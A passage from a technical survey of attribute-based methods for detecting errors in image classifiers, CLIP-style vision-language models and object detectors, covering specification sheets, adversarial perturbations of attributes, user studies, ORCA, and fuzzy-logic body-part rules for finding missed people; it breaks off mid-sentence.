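In *Towards Transparent Systems* (2014), Bansal, Farhadi and Parikh proposed summarising a classifier's errors in a "specification sheet", a short list of the conditions under which the classifier tends to fail. The sheet shows which kinds of error recur, which explaining errors one at a time does not. One condition for an animal classifier was "is small, has pads, and is not strong". For a system that recognises celebrities, a sheet might list harsh lighting or faces that don't look at the camera.

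The method describes each image with yes-or-no attributes and first groups the misclassified images into clusters. For each cluster, it trains a logistic regression to separate the cluster's images from the correctly classified ones. A penalty on the weights keeps most of them at zero, so only a few attributes describe the cluster. Each misclassified image then moves to the cluster whose regression gives it the highest score. The training and reassignment repeat until nothing changes, which took about four rounds on average.

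Bansal and colleagues tested the sheets on 60 celebrities and 37 kinds of animal, with classifiers that were right only 55% and 40% of the time. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, counting errors as the positive class. Random scores would get 45% on faces and 61% on animals, which are the classifiers' error rates. Following a sheet with perfect knowledge of the attributes gave 55% and 71%, so the sheets capture some, but far from all, of the pattern in the errors.

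An automatic version combined 21 sheets and reached 68% on faces, compared with 64% for a confidence score based on entropy. On animals, both reached 77%. The automatic version also used that entropy as an input, so the comparison does not show how well the attributes would do alone.

Ordinary people could apply the descriptions fairly well. Groups of ten online workers looked at an image and a list of attributes and voted on whether the image fitted the list. The majority was right 85% of the time for faces and 74% for animals. But a typical sheet for faces had 11 conditions with about seven attributes each, which is a lot to check before every prediction. Arranging the conditions as a tree reduced this to about ten conditions with four attributes each.

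Specification sheets require many errors to summarise. The traffic-sign classifier made only about 92 errors on its test set, too few to form a dozen reliable clusters. The sheets also describe correlations, so a listed attribute may not cause the failures.

### Attributes under adversarial perturbation

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, often invisible to people, that an attacker calculates in order to cause an error. Gulshad, Akata and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Misclassifications by Attributes*, studied what such changes do to the attributes. They started from a correctly classified image x_0 and changed it step by step:

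x_{i+1} = clip_ε(x_i + α · sign(∇L))

Here L is the classifier's loss for the true class, and ∇L is how the loss changes with each pixel. Each step moves every pixel by α in the direction that raises the loss. Clipping keeps every pixel within ε of its original value.

A linear map then computed attributes from the features of the attacked network. These attributes provided a second classifier, which assigned each image to the class with the closest prototype. The attack was designed to mislead only the ordinary classifier.

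| Dataset | Images | Classes | Attributes | Attribute-based classifier, original images | Ordinary classifier, original images | Ordinary classifier, ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals with Attributes 2 | 37,322 | 50 | 85 | 93.8% | 93.5% | 70.5% |
| Large attribute dataset | 78,017 | 230 | 359 | 82.8% | 80.0% | 50.0% |
| CUB birds | 11,788 | 200 | 312 | 76.9% | 81.0% | 31% |

The attribute-based classifier's accuracy also fell, by about 20 percentage points on both animals and birds. The attack did not target the attributes, but they still moved towards the wrong class because they come from the same features as the prediction. In one example, the network correctly recognised a painted bunting, and the attributes included a red belly and a blue head. After the attack, it predicted "herring gull", with a white belly and a white head.

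Gulshad, Metzen and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarial Examples with Attributes*, measured how far the attributes move. For most misclassified images, the attribute vector ended up closer to the wrong class's prototype than to the true class's. They used only the 20% of attributes that changed most, so the shift over the whole vector may be smaller.

The attributes therefore explain the error, but they also make it look coherent. "White belly, white head" is a good reason to predict a gull, and an attribute check against the gull prototype would reveal no problem, even though a person looking at the photograph would see that the head is blue.

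The shift is not always complete, though. After the attack on the birds, the ordinary classifier was right on 31% of the images and the attribute-based one on roughly 57%. So for at least a quarter of the images, the attributes still fitted the true species best while the ordinary prediction was wrong, and comparing the two classifiers would reveal those errors. Gulshad and colleagues suggest that the attribute-based classifier holds up better because an attack has to change many attributes to turn one bird species into another. Another possible reason is that the attack only had to push the features past the output layer's boundary between two species, and the attribute map may draw that boundary elsewhere.

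They also used a separate object detector to look for the attributes in the images. In the examples they show, it could find attributes that both classes share, such as a long tail, but usually not those that belong only to the wrong class. This is a promising test of an explanation, because the detector does not depend on the attacked network's features. They give no figures for how often the test works.

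Training the classifier on perturbed images raised its accuracy on the perturbed animal images from 70.5% to 92.2% and moved the attributes back towards the true class. Researchers have also proposed detecting adversarial images through their attributes, but later work showed that this defence fails against attacks adapted to it.

### Do the reasons help people?

Many studies have asked people whether they liked an explanation or found it accurate. In *Semantic Network Interpretation*, Guo and Farrell asked online workers whether they preferred attribute lists or visualisations that highlight part of the image, and 41.5% chose the attributes.

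Guo and Farrell also asked whether the attributes were accurate. Workers accepted 80.1% of the top five attributes for single units of the network, ranging from 94% for the first to 53% for the fifth. They accepted 75.8% of the attributes in explanations of whole predictions (76.3% when the prediction was right and 73.8% when it was wrong). How well the attributes fitted the photograph would therefore have given a person very little help in telling right predictions from wrong ones.

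Zhou and colleagues had raters compare explanations of the same prediction. On average, raters found attribute contributions with maps more reasonable than a single map without attribute names. In a second test, raters compared explanations from two networks that had made the same prediction. They tended to prefer ResNet-50's explanations to those from less accurate networks, and mostly rated the two as equal when the other network was a mirrored copy of ResNet-50. The explanations therefore helped people choose the better network, but raters never had to decide whether a particular prediction was wrong.

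In *Explainable Visual Anomaly Detection via Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), 32 people judged whether a system had correctly detected defects in product photographs and whether its explanation was helpful. An explanation counted as misleading if a person found it helpful but was wrong about whether the prediction was correct. Of the three systems tested, the attribute-based one had the lowest share of misleading explanations, at 3.1%. This share also depends on the system's accuracy, because people who accept every prediction are wrong only when the system is wrong.

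In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) found that attributes could make people agree with a model without making them more accurate. They tested concept bottleneck models, in which a user can correct an attribute and see the prediction change. Twelve people with expertise in dermatology diagnosed skin conditions from ten images each, and 104 other people played blackjack while a model suggested moves.

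People agreed with the model more often when they could see its attributes, but they sometimes trusted it when it was wrong, and their accuracy did not improve significantly. Only 7 of the 12 experts and 23 of the 52 blackjack players who could correct attributes ever did so. The blackjack players were split into eight groups of about 13, so the study could easily have missed a modest improvement in accuracy.

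A larger study gives clearer evidence that attributes can help people notice errors. In the first experiment of *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, 363 people classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent. Each person saw ten emails, and the model was wrong about two of them. One group got no help, and a second saw the model's prediction. A third also saw the model's attributes, such as "time pressure" and "reply request", and a fourth could also change the attributes.

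| Help from the model | Accuracy on all emails | Accuracy when the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | not given |
| Prediction only | 81% | 55% |
| Prediction and attributes | 83% | 68% |
| Prediction and attributes that people could change | 83% | not given |

When the model was wrong, people who saw its attributes were right 13 percentage points more often than those who saw only its prediction. The evidence for this difference is fairly weak, because the p-value was 0.047 after correction for multiple comparisons and each person saw only two emails that the model got wrong. People who could change attributes did so mainly when the model had got them wrong, which is how such a system should work.

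In the second experiment, 342 people had to tell apart two species of sparrow. From both experiments, the study concludes that attributes improve on the prediction alone only when the task seems difficult, the attributes are easy to recognise, and people interact with the model. Wrong attributes may also reduce people's trust in the model.

An improvement on errors adds little to overall accuracy when errors are rare. A gain of 13 points on a fifth of the emails raises overall accuracy by at most 2.6 points. With the traffic-sign classifier, which is wrong on 0.73% of images, the same gain would add about 0.1 points. People who almost never see an error may also stop looking for one. Showing them only the predictions that a check has rejected would make errors much more common among the images they see.

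## Attribute checks in vision-language models

Vision-language models already place images and text in the same space, so they don't need a trained projection. To check a photograph for a crest, a user writes "a crested head" and measures how close the image is to that phrase in the space.

### Scoring an image against a sentence

Most research on attribute checks in vision-language models uses CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP consists of two networks, one that turns an image into a vector and one that turns a text into a vector of the same length. OpenAI trained them together on 400 million image-text pairs to produce similar vectors for matching images and texts and dissimilar vectors for mismatched ones.

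CLIP classifies an image by comparing the image's vector v with the vector t_c of a sentence for each class c, such as "a photo of a camel". Nguyen and colleagues give the score of a class as 100 times the cosine similarity of v and t_c. A softmax turns these scores into probabilities. Suppose an image has a similarity of 0.28 to "a photo of a camel" and 0.25 to "a photo of a horse". The scores are 28 and 25, and if these are the only two classes, the lead of 3 gives "camel" a probability of 95%. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because it needs class names but no labelled images of the classes.

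A vision-language model can score a written attribute by the similarity between its text vector and the image vector v. If all vectors are scaled to length one and the text vectors of k attributes form the rows of a matrix T, then Tv lists the image's similarity to each attribute. This is a linear projection whose matrix comes from the text network, so adding an attribute only requires writing another phrase.

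The resulting numbers are harder to interpret than those from the traffic-sign projection, where 1 stands for "present" and 0 for "absent". Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition*, note that CLIP's similarities are all positive. A similarity of 0.22 to "webbed feet" therefore does not by itself show whether a bird has webbed feet. It has to be compared with the similarities of other phrases or other images. In their examples, changing a single attribute's similarity by only 0.03 corrected a wrong prediction.

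The matrix T also works only on CLIP's own image vectors, so anyone checking a different classifier this way has to run CLIP alongside it.

### Attribute lists written by language models

One person can describe 43 traffic signs by hand, but describing the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, would take much longer. In *Visual Classification via Description from Large Language Models*, Menon and Vondrick (2022) asked the language model GPT-3 which visual features help to distinguish each class in a photo. They combined each answer with the class name, as in "tiger, which has stripes". They included the name because many attributes are relative. For example, a mouse's "long tail" is shorter than an elephant's "short tail".

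A class's score is the average similarity between the image and that class's phrases. The individual similarities serve as the explanation. In one example, CLIP mistook an airliner for an albatross when it compared the image only with class names. With the attributes, it chose "airliner" because the image matched the features of an aircraft better than those of a bird.

People can also edit the attribute lists. GPT-3's description of a wedding included a groom in a tuxedo, so the classifier favoured Western weddings. Menon and Vondrick added other clothing, such as kimonos and dashikis, and accuracy on weddings from other cultures rose considerably.

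However, GPT-3 received only the name of each class, and some names are ambiguous. For "Vespa", which in ImageNet means a scooter, it described a wasp, the word's meaning in Italian. In *Waffling around for Performance*, Roth, Kim and colleagues (2023) found "webbed feet" in the list for Peking duck, a dish. GPT-3 also described jackfruit partly by taste and smell, which photographs can't show.

*Language in a Bottle* (Yang, Panagopoulou et al., 2022) introduces LaBo, a method that filters the lists automatically. LaBo collects 500 sentences per class from GPT-3, uses a smaller language model to split them into short attributes, and deletes the class names. It then chooses a fixed number of attributes per class by two criteria.

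The first is how well an attribute separates the classes. LaBo averages the attribute's similarity to the training images of each class y and divides by the total over all classes, which gives shares p_y that add up to one. The attribute's score is

D = Σ_y p_y log p_y

With three classes, an attribute with shares of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 scores −0.64, while one with equal shares scores −1.10, so an attribute that mostly fits one class scores higher. The second criterion, coverage, favors a selection in which every rejected candidate closely resembles a chosen one, so that the list does not fill up with variants of "has a brown head".

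LaBo then trains a weight for each attribute and class. Across 11 datasets, the resulting classifier was right 63% of the time with one labelled image per class, compared with 52% for a classifier trained directly on CLIP's image vectors. With all the training images, it was slightly less accurate, at 86% against 87%.

LaBo usually uses 50 attributes per class, which comes to 10,000 for the 200 bird species in CUB, far too many for anyone to read. Yan and colleagues looked for a much shorter list. They trained a small set of vectors to separate the classes, keeping the vectors close to the region where CLIP's text vectors lie, and then replaced each one with the nearest attribute from GPT-3's lists. With 32 attributes in total, their classifier identified 60% of the birds, compared with 53% for a classifier that used CLIP's similarities to the 312 attributes that came with the dataset. They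 used the class labels to choose their attributes, though, so the comparison does not show that GPT-3 describes birds better than the dataset's attributes do.

Newer prompts include some of this filtering in their instructions. *Beyond Heuristic Prompting* (2026), for example, prompts a language model for concrete, distinct visual attributes, preferably of no more than six words each.

### ORCA: counting whose attributes come first

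Nguyen and colleagues turned such lists into a test for errors, which they call ORCA, short for Ordinal Ranking of Concept Activation. It works in four steps:

1. Give every class a list of K attributes.
2. Compute the image's similarity to all attributes of all classes. On ImageNet, with 25 attributes per class, that makes 25,000 similarities.
3. Sort them and keep the K highest.
4. Predict the class with the most attributes among those K. The confidence is the number of its attributes there, divided by K.

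If the image clearly shows a camel, the attributes of "camel" should fill all K places, giving a confidence of 1. A mixture of attributes from several classes gives a lower confidence and suggests an error.

This version, ORCA-B, ignores the order within the top K. A second version, ORCA-R, gives more weight to higher places. The attribute in place i gets the weight

w_i = log(K + 2 − i) / Σ_j log(K + 2 − j)

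where j runs over all K places, so the weights add up to one. ORCA-R predicts the class with the largest total weight and uses that total as its confidence. For K = 5, the weights are 0.27, 0.24, 0.21, 0.17 and 0.11.

Suppose there are three classes, ship, truck and airplane, with five attributes each. The 15 similarities for an image might put these classes' attributes in the top five places:

| Classes of the top five attributes, in order | ORCA-B | ORCA-R |
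|---|---|---|
| ship, ship, ship, ship, ship | ship, 1.00 | ship, 1.00 |
| ship, ship, truck, ship, airplane | ship, 0.60 | ship, 0.68 |
| truck, airplane, ship, ship, ship | ship, 0.60 | ship, 0.48 |
| truck, truck, ship, ship, airplane | tie, 0.40 | truck, 0.52 |

ORCA-B gives the second and third images the same confidence, although the best match for the third is an attribute of a truck. ORCA-R gives them different confidences, so a threshold of 0.5 would accept the second and reject the third. ORCA-R also resolves the tie in the last row.

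Unlike the traffic-sign check, ORCA lists only the attributes that a class should have, so it cannot detect a line through a sign when the predicted sign should have none. It also has no groups of mutually exclusive values. In ORCA, a conflict means that attributes from different lists score highly together. Because ORCA makes its own prediction from the attributes, it replaces the original classifier instead of checking it.

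In one of Nguyen and colleagues' examples, standard CLIP labelled a photograph of a ship near a road "automobile" with high confidence. ORCA ranked "four wheels" and "road vehicle" from the automobile list alongside "cargo area" and "trailer" from the truck list, and this mix lowered the confidence. The attributes also suggest that the road caused the error. In another example, a distant sailboat on water that looked like sky scored highly on attributes of airplanes and birds.

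### How well ORCA detects errors

Nguyen and colleagues tested ORCA on everyday photographs (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet) and satellite images (EuroSAT and RESISC45). The table gives the results for CLIP with the ViT-B/32 image network. Each cell shows AUROC (higher is better) followed by FPR95 (lower is better). FPR95 is the share of wrong predictions accepted when 95% of correct ones are accepted. The first two methods use softmax confidence.

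| Dataset | Class names only | Average of attributes | ORCA-B | ORCA-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.92 / 58.66 | 89.28 / 58.77 | 87.34 / 50.52 | 89.00 / 52.70 |
| CIFAR-100 | 81.15 / 71.09 | 82.54 / 67.38 | 83.35 / 67.35 | 83.40 / 67.00 |
| ImageNet | 79.44 / 72.91 | 80.77 / 71.34 | 80.77 / 69.19 | 80.91 / 71.70 |
| EuroSAT | 76.42 / 80.24 | 73.93 / 77.54 | 76.20 / 77.80 | 77.55 / 71.29 |
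| RESISC45 | 77.92 / 80.35 | 77.47 / 82.25 | 77.71 / 86.31 | 78.24 / 76.52 |

The gains are mostly small, and neither ORCA-B nor ORCA-R is best in every comparison. On ImageNet, ORCA-B lowers FPR95 from 72.91% to 69.19%, but simply averaging the attributes achieves 1.6 points of that 3.7-point reduction. ORCA-R has the best AUROC on ImageNet, at 80.91%, but its FPR95 is slightly worse than with simple averaging. On RESISC45, ORCA-B raises FPR95 from 80.35% to 86.31%.

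ORCA-B's coarse confidence scale may contribute to these swings. With K = 10, it has only ten possible values, so many images have the same confidence, and there may be no threshold that accepts close to 95% of the correct predictions.

ORCA-R does best on EuroSAT, where it cuts FPR95 from 80.24% to 71.29% and raises classification accuracy from 41% to 50%. A user still could not rely on it, because at the threshold that accepts 95% of correct predictions, 43% of the accepted predictions would be wrong (35.6 wrong and 47.5 correct out of every 100 images).

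The change in accuracy also complicates the comparison, because each method makes its own predictions and so has its own errors to detect. A method can get a better AUROC because its confidence is more informative or because its remaining errors are easier to spot. Testing all the scores on the same fixed set of predictions would separate these two explanations.

The methods also used different information. For datasets with few classes, Nguyen and colleagues picked the ten most distinctive attributes by hand from GPT-3.5's answers. For datasets with more classes, they took LaBo's candidates and kept those with the highest average similarity to the images of each class. This requires labelled images, which classification by class name does not. On CIFAR-100, results improved as the list length K rose from 5 to 20.

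A more basic limit is that ORCA uses the same model to classify an image and to check the prediction, so it can miss coherent errors, as the traffic-sign check does. If CLIP's vector for a distant sailboat is close to its vector for an airplane, the top K attributes may all be airplane attributes, and ORCA would report a confidence of 1 for a wrong prediction.

The text network can also introduce errors. Menon and Vondrick searched for the images closest to "lion, which has tawny or golden fur" and found two Chow Chows among the top ten. They suspect that the breed's Chinese name, which contains the word for lion, brought the two classes closer together. Using CLIP's attributes to check a separately trained classifier would probably reduce the number of errors that the classifier and the check share, although CLIP's mistakes would then cause false alarms.

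### Descriptions compared with random words

Attribute-based methods give CLIP many texts per class instead of one, so their gains might come from averaging over more texts, whatever they mean. Roth and colleagues tested this by replacing GPT-3's descriptions with random words and characters, so that "waffle, which has a grid pattern" became something like "waffle, which has foot loud". They used 30 random phrases per class and measured accuracy on eight datasets with ViT-B/32.

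| Text added to the class name | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 57.3% |
| GPT-3's descriptions of the class | 58.6% |
| Random words and characters | 58.6% |
| The same random selection of GPT-3's descriptions for every class | 58.2% |
| Another class's descriptions | 55.0% |

Random text did as well as the real descriptions on one version of CLIP, and the descriptions were ahead by only 0.2 and 0.6 percentage points on two others. Random text probably works this well because every phrase contains the class name, and averaging over many variants of a phrase gives a steadier estimate of where that class lies in CLIP's shared image-text space.

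The gain was also smaller than it first seemed. Menon and Vondrick reported an improvement of 4.5 points on ImageNet with ViT-B/32, but their baseline prompt was only the class name. When Roth and colleagues began both the baseline and the attribute prompts with "A photo of", the improvement fell to 1.1 points.

CLIP makes some use of the descriptions, because swapping them between classes lowered average accuracy below that of the class name alone. But the effect depends strongly on the subject. The swap reduced accuracy from 43% to 34% on satellite images, while accuracy on birds stayed at 52.5%. Since CLIP classifies birds equally well with the wrong species' beak and plumage in the text, its similarities to those attributes are unlikely to reveal that it has confused two species.

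Yan and colleagues found that random words also performed well in a different setup, which left out the class names and trained a linear classifier on the similarities between images and attributes. With 512 attributes, accuracy on birds was 67.6% using GPT-3's attributes and 64.8% using random words. On CIFAR-100, the difference was only 0.2 percentage points.

They suggest that the text vectors of random words are nearly perpendicular, so that together they preserve the image vector. A little algebra shows why this would be enough. The image vector v has 512 entries here, and the similarities are a = Tv. A linear classifier with weights u on the similarities computes

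u · a = u · Tv = (Tᵀu) · v

If the 512 text vectors are linearly independent, Tᵀu can be any vector. Training can then produce any linear classifier on the original image features, regardless of what the texts mean. Good accuracy in a model with thousands of attributes is therefore not evidence that the attributes match their names.

The meaning of the attributes matters when there are few of them. With four attributes, accuracy on birds was 13.0% using attributes from GPT-3 and 2.4% using random words. However, attributes alone are a weak substitute for class names. When Yan and colleagues had CLIP recognise ImageNet's animals from attributes, without class names or training, accuracy fell from 59% to 9%.

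Ma, Rietdorf and colleagues (2024), in *Does VLM Classification Benefit from LLM Description Semantics?*, answered the objection with a stricter test. Each class gets one text that includes its name, and all its other texts omit the name. For apple pie, these might be "an image of apple pie", "crispy brown crust" and "graham cracker crust". Random strings then bring no gain, because nothing ties them to the class.

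One method selects descriptions for each image. CLIP first uses the class names to find a few candidate classes. The method then uses a small number of labelled images to find which descriptions fit one candidate better than the others. For example, "sailing through the air" separates an albatross from a penguin, but "is a seabird" fits both. With at most five selected descriptions per class, accuracy on birds was 53.8%, compared with 51.8% for GPT-3's own lists of up to 13. On ImageNet, it was 62.6% compared with 62.0%.

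This is good evidence that the content of some descriptions helps, though not by much. It does not show that the selected descriptions are true, because the method chooses them by their similarity to images, not by whether the class has the attribute. For example, a description could separate two bird species because of the backgrounds they usually appear against.

Later results are mixed. *DesCLIP* (2025) reports that descriptions from language models consistently improved on handwritten templates. In *[CLS] and [EOS] Tokens are not Enough for CLIP-based Class-Incremental Learning* (2026), descriptions by the much newer GPT-5.4 gave about the same overall performance as a fixed phrase, with gains on several datasets. Both results concern models that learn new classes over time. Comparing descriptions with templates cannot settle the question, because the texts differ in meaning and often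 in number.

These experiments all measured classification accuracy, so they are only indirect evidence about ORCA. Nguyen and colleagues' tests included a useful control that averaged CLIP over many templates without attributes. FPR95 barely changed on ImageNet (72.89%) and rose to 89.19% on EuroSAT, so adding more texts is not enough by itself to improve error detection. Random text is a stronger control than templates, because Roth and colleagues got higher accuracy with it (56.3% against 55.6% on 11 datasets).

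Nguyen and colleagues did not test ORCA with random phrases after the class names, or with attribute lists swapped between classes. As with random attributes for traffic signs, if ORCA detected errors equally well with these changes, that would show that the meaning of the attributes does not help to detect errors.

### Do the model's categories match people's?

Using attribute lists assumes that a model groups things roughly as people do. If "has feathers" fits all birds, the model's vectors for birds should lie close together. In *Explaining, Verifying, and Aligning Semantic Hierarchies in Vision-Language Model Embeddings*, Schwalbe, Keser and colleagues (2026) examined this in 13 vision-language models, including nine versions of CLIP.

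One method builds a tree of classes by averaging the vectors of each class and repeatedly merging the two closest groups. Each merged group gets the average of its two parts' vectors and the name of a nearby WordNet entry. The class vectors can come from images, text or a mixture of both. One tree built from images placed bird and deer together under "avifaunal", which means "of birds".

To compare a tree with human knowledge, they use three ontologies, which are databases of what is a kind of what: SUMO, OpenCyc and YAGO. They match every group in the tree to the most specific ontology entry that covers all its classes. A link from a group to one of its parts then scores

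min(1, 2/δ)

where δ is the number of steps down the ontology from the first entry to the second. A link from "animal" to "canine" that skips only "mammal" has δ = 2 and scores 1, and one that covers four steps scores 0.5. A link from "canine" to "equine" scores 0, because a horse is not a kind of dog. The tree's consistency is the average over all links.

Across 156 combinations of model, dataset and input type, higher zero-shot accuracy was associated with lower consistency, with correlations of −0.46 for SUMO, −0.30 for YAGO and −0.22 for OpenCyc. Schwalbe and colleagues conclude that there is a trade-off between telling classes apart and organising them as people do.

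The negative correlation between accuracy and consistency is weak evidence that more accurate models are less consistent, because it mixes very different datasets. On CIFAR-10, average accuracy was 87% and consistency with SUMO was about 0.81. On the bird dataset, accuracy was 49% and consistency was about 0.98, presumably because a general ontology makes few distinctions among birds that a tree could violate. Such differences between datasets produce a negative correlation even if no model has to sacrifice accuracy for consistency. Each model's average consistency with SUMO fell between 0.86 and 0.89, a narrow range, and the most accurate model, a version of Google's SigLIP, was also the most consistent with both SUMO and YAGO.

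The type of input made a clearer difference. Trees built from texts agreed slightly better with the ontologies, but images gave much higher accuracy (74% against 52%). The two networks of the same model often produced very different trees. Attribute checks compare vectors from the two networks, so this mismatch could directly affect them.

The trees can also guide a prediction. Starting at the top, the method moves to whichever branch is more similar to the image, which gives a readable path such as "animal, mammal, cat". It stops early if neither branch is similar enough, and might then answer "vehicle" instead of guessing a particular kind. This works best with few classes. Following the tree kept 94% of the zero-shot accuracy on CIFAR-10, but only 26% on ImageNet. Early stopping avoided some wrong branches on the larger datasets, but the answers were no closer to the true class in SUMO.

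Schwalbe and colleagues also tried to make a model's categories fit a chosen tree more closely without retraining the model. They set a target distance for every pair of images, which combines the original distance between the images with the distance between the images' classes in the tree, and subtracts part of the original distance between the classes. UMAP, a method normally used to plot high-dimensional data in two dimensions, then finds new positions that fit these targets. A small two-layer network learns to move any image or text vector in the same way.

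The test covered four models on CIFAR-10, using trees that fit SUMO as targets. The distance to the target fell by 11% to 29%, depending on the model. Zero-shot accuracy with text fell by 17 to 22 percentage points, for example from 95% to 73% for the largest version of CLIP. That is a large loss for a modest change on a dataset with only ten classes, and an attribute check would have to catch many errors to make up for it.

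## Attribute checks for object detectors

A classifier gives one answer per image, and a check only has to test that answer. An object detector must find every object as well as classify it, so it outputs a list of boxes, each with a class and a confidence score. If it misses an object, there is no prediction to check.

### Missed, invented and misplaced objects

As with masks, testers judge a predicted box by its intersection over union (IoU) with the true box, which is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. A box of the right size, shifted sideways by a fifth of its width, has an IoU of 0.8/1.2 = 0.67. It passes at a threshold of 0.5 and fails at 0.7, so the number of errors depends on the threshold.

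A false positive is a box that matches no object. The object may be nonexistent, or the detector may have found a real object but put the box in the wrong place. A false negative, or miss, is an object that no box matches. *LFA* (2026), which describes a monitor for detectors in automated cars, matches boxes only with objects of the same class, so a pedestrian labelled "car" counts as both a nonexistent car and a missed pedestrian.

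Misses are the hardest errors to check for. As *TRIM* (2026) points out, a missed object may leave no candidate box, so there is no low confidence score to look for. Without a box, there is also no predicted class whose attributes a check could compare with the image.

Because one image can contain several errors, researchers also have to decide when to count a detector's output for the whole image as wrong. Earlier monitors learned to predict a detector's average precision on an image, but *LFA* notes that averaging over classes can hide a single missed object. It counts an image as faulty if the detector missed any object in it. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which tests monitors for cameras that help aircraft land, also treats false positives as faults. Such rules are strict on crowded scenes. If a detector has a 95% chance of finding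 each person, independently of the others, it has only a 36% chance of finding everyone in a group of 20.

### A rule about body parts

Schwalbe and colleagues look for people a detector has missed by checking for body parts where it has drawn no person box. They locate the body parts with rough masks they computed from the features of two detectors, Mask R-CNN and EfficientDet D1. If the features indicate an arm outside every person box, for example, the detector has probably missed someone.

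The rule is "if a pixel belongs to a body part, it belongs to a person". Each pixel gets two values between 0 and 1. The first, a, combines the masks for eyes, arms, wrists, legs and ankles. The second, b, is the confidence of the person box that covers the pixel, or 0 if no box does.

In ordinary logic, "if a, then b" means the same as "not a, or b", and it is either true or false. Fuzzy logic extends this to degrees of truth, and there are several ways to do so. Schwalbe and colleagues obtained their main results with two of them, Łukasiewicz logic and product logic:

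| | Łukasiewicz logic | Product logic |
|---|---|---|
| not a | 1 − a | 1 − a |
| a or b | min(1, a + b) | a + b − ab |
| if a, then b | min(1, 1 − a + b) | 1 − a + ab |
| Alarm value (one minus the line above) | max(0, a − b) | a(1 − b) |

Suppose that at one pixel the arm mask is 0.6, the wrist mask is 0.3 and the other masks are 0. The only person box there has a confidence of 0.2.

- In Łukasiewicz logic, a = 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9. The rule has a truth value of 1 − 0.9 + 0.2 = 0.3, so the alarm value is 0.7.
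- In product logic, a = 0.6 + 0.3 − 0.18 = 0.72. The rule has a truth value of 1 − 0.72 + 0.72 × 0.2 = 0.42, so the alarm value is 0.58.

Both raise an alarm at a threshold of 0.5. If the box's confidence were 0.9, the alarm values would fall to 0 and 0.07.

Ordinary logic would also raise an alarm here, because the arm mask is above 0.5 and the box's confidence is below it. But if the arm and wrist masks were both 0.45, neither would count as a body part, and ordinary logic would raise no alarm. The fuzzy versions combine the two weak signals and still give alarm values of 0.7 and 0.56. But they also combine noise, so five masks at 0.1 each give a = 0.5 in Łukasiewicz logic and 0.41 in product logic.

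The definition of "if" also matters. Another standard definition in product logic is min(1, b/a). At a background pixel with a = 0.02 and b = 0.01, where there is almost certainly neither a body part nor a person, this ratio gives a truth value of only 0.5, while "not a, or b" gives 0.98. Schwalbe and colleagues dropped the ratio version because it caused many false alarms in preliminary tests.

They compute one alarm value per image by averaging the pixel values in every 33 × 33 pixel window and taking the highest average. The window is about as tall as a typical head in their test images. Averaging suppresses isolated noisy pixels but keeps solid patches, such as a whole arm.

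### How many missed people the rule reveals

The test used COCO, a large public collection of everyday photographs. The alarm value distinguished pixels of missed people from all other pixels with an AUROC of 83% to 85%. For whole images, the best AUROC was only 63% for Mask R-CNN and 70% for EfficientDet. The AUROC probably dropped because most pixels are easy background, while one misleading patch is enough to cause a false alarm for a whole image.

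For EfficientDet, Schwalbe and colleagues highlight a threshold at which the alarm catches at least 98% of faulty images (recall) and at least 60% of alarms are correct (precision). How good this is depends on the share of images that are faulty. They put that share at 27.7%, but judging by their scores, this figure seems to apply only to Mask R-CNN.

One of these scores, F10, combines precision and recall and gives recall far more weight. An alarm that goes off for every image has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the share p of faulty images, so its F10 is 101p/(100p + 1). For p = 27.7%, this is 0.975, the same as the best score any version of the rule reached on Mask R-CNN. The alarm would match the best score on EfficientDet, 0.993, if p were about 58%.

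If 58% of EfficientDet's images are faulty, raising an alarm on every image would give a precision of 58% and a recall of 100%. The highlighted threshold is barely better, since it rejects about 95% of all images. A high threshold is more useful because at least 95% of its alarms were right, and they caught at least 10% of the faulty images. The rule is therefore better at confirming some misses than at finding most of them.

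Fuzzy logic helped mainly when the threshold was not tuned. At the default of 0.5, it raised the F1 score, which weights precision and recall equally, from 0.15 to as much as 0.30 on Mask R-CNN and from 0.41 to 0.59 on EfficientDet. With the best threshold for each version, the gain was about 0.01.

Reversing the rule to "a person should have a body part" tests for invented people. The AUROC reached 93% for Mask R-CNN, but the best F1 score was only 0.25, which could mean, for example, catching half of the invented people with five out of six alarms false. As with the traffic signs, the F1 score is low because the errors are rare. Only 1.6% of the detector's person boxes were invented.

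The rule also helps developers find patterns in a detector's mistakes. Schwalbe and colleagues looked through the images that broke the rule most clearly and found that EfficientDet missed people whose faces were only slightly covered. Mask R-CNN drew boxes that were too small when something in front of a person split the body into separate pieces, and it seemed to confuse features of people with those of animals and puppets. Schwalbe and colleagues suggest adding pictures of partly hidden people to the training data.

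They name several limits of their method. A mask can be wrong because its training examples were biased or because the detector's features don't represent the body part well. Low-resolution masks spill over the edges of correct boxes and cause false alarms there. The rules also contain human assumptions about anatomy, which could lead to unfair safety guarantees. For instance, a monitor that requires every person to have visible legs would flag correct detections of people in wheelchairs. A broken rule also does not always mean the detector made an error.

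Like the traffic-sign check, the rule doesn't catch errors that leave no evidence in the network's features. For example, if the network misses a pedestrian in fog and its features show no trace of an arm or leg, the rule won't flag the mistake.

### A second model that examines each box

A separate model does not depend on the detector's features. In Keser, Schwalbe and colleagues (2023), *Interpretable Model-Agnostic Plausibility Verification for 2D Object Detectors*, the second model is a small concept bottleneck model. The check has four steps:

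1. Cut out the image inside each predicted box and resize it.
2. Pass it through a filter that removes colour.
3. Have the second model score ten parts and predict a class from the scores. The parts are head, arm, torso, leg and hand for people, and wheel, window, headlight, door and licence plate for cars.
4. Raise an alarm if this class differs from the detector's.

The check needs only the image and the boxes, so it works with any detector. The second model learned to identify parts from Broden, the dataset with labelled image regions. On ordinary test images from Broden, it identified each part with 90% to 95% accuracy.

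The filter is an edge detector that turns the colour image into a single grey one. Its formula comes from a physical theory of how materials reflect light, and it keeps the edges largely the same when the lighting changes. Training adjusts one number in it, which sets how much fine detail survives and how much noise the filter removes. Without this filter, the second model failed badly on altered images:

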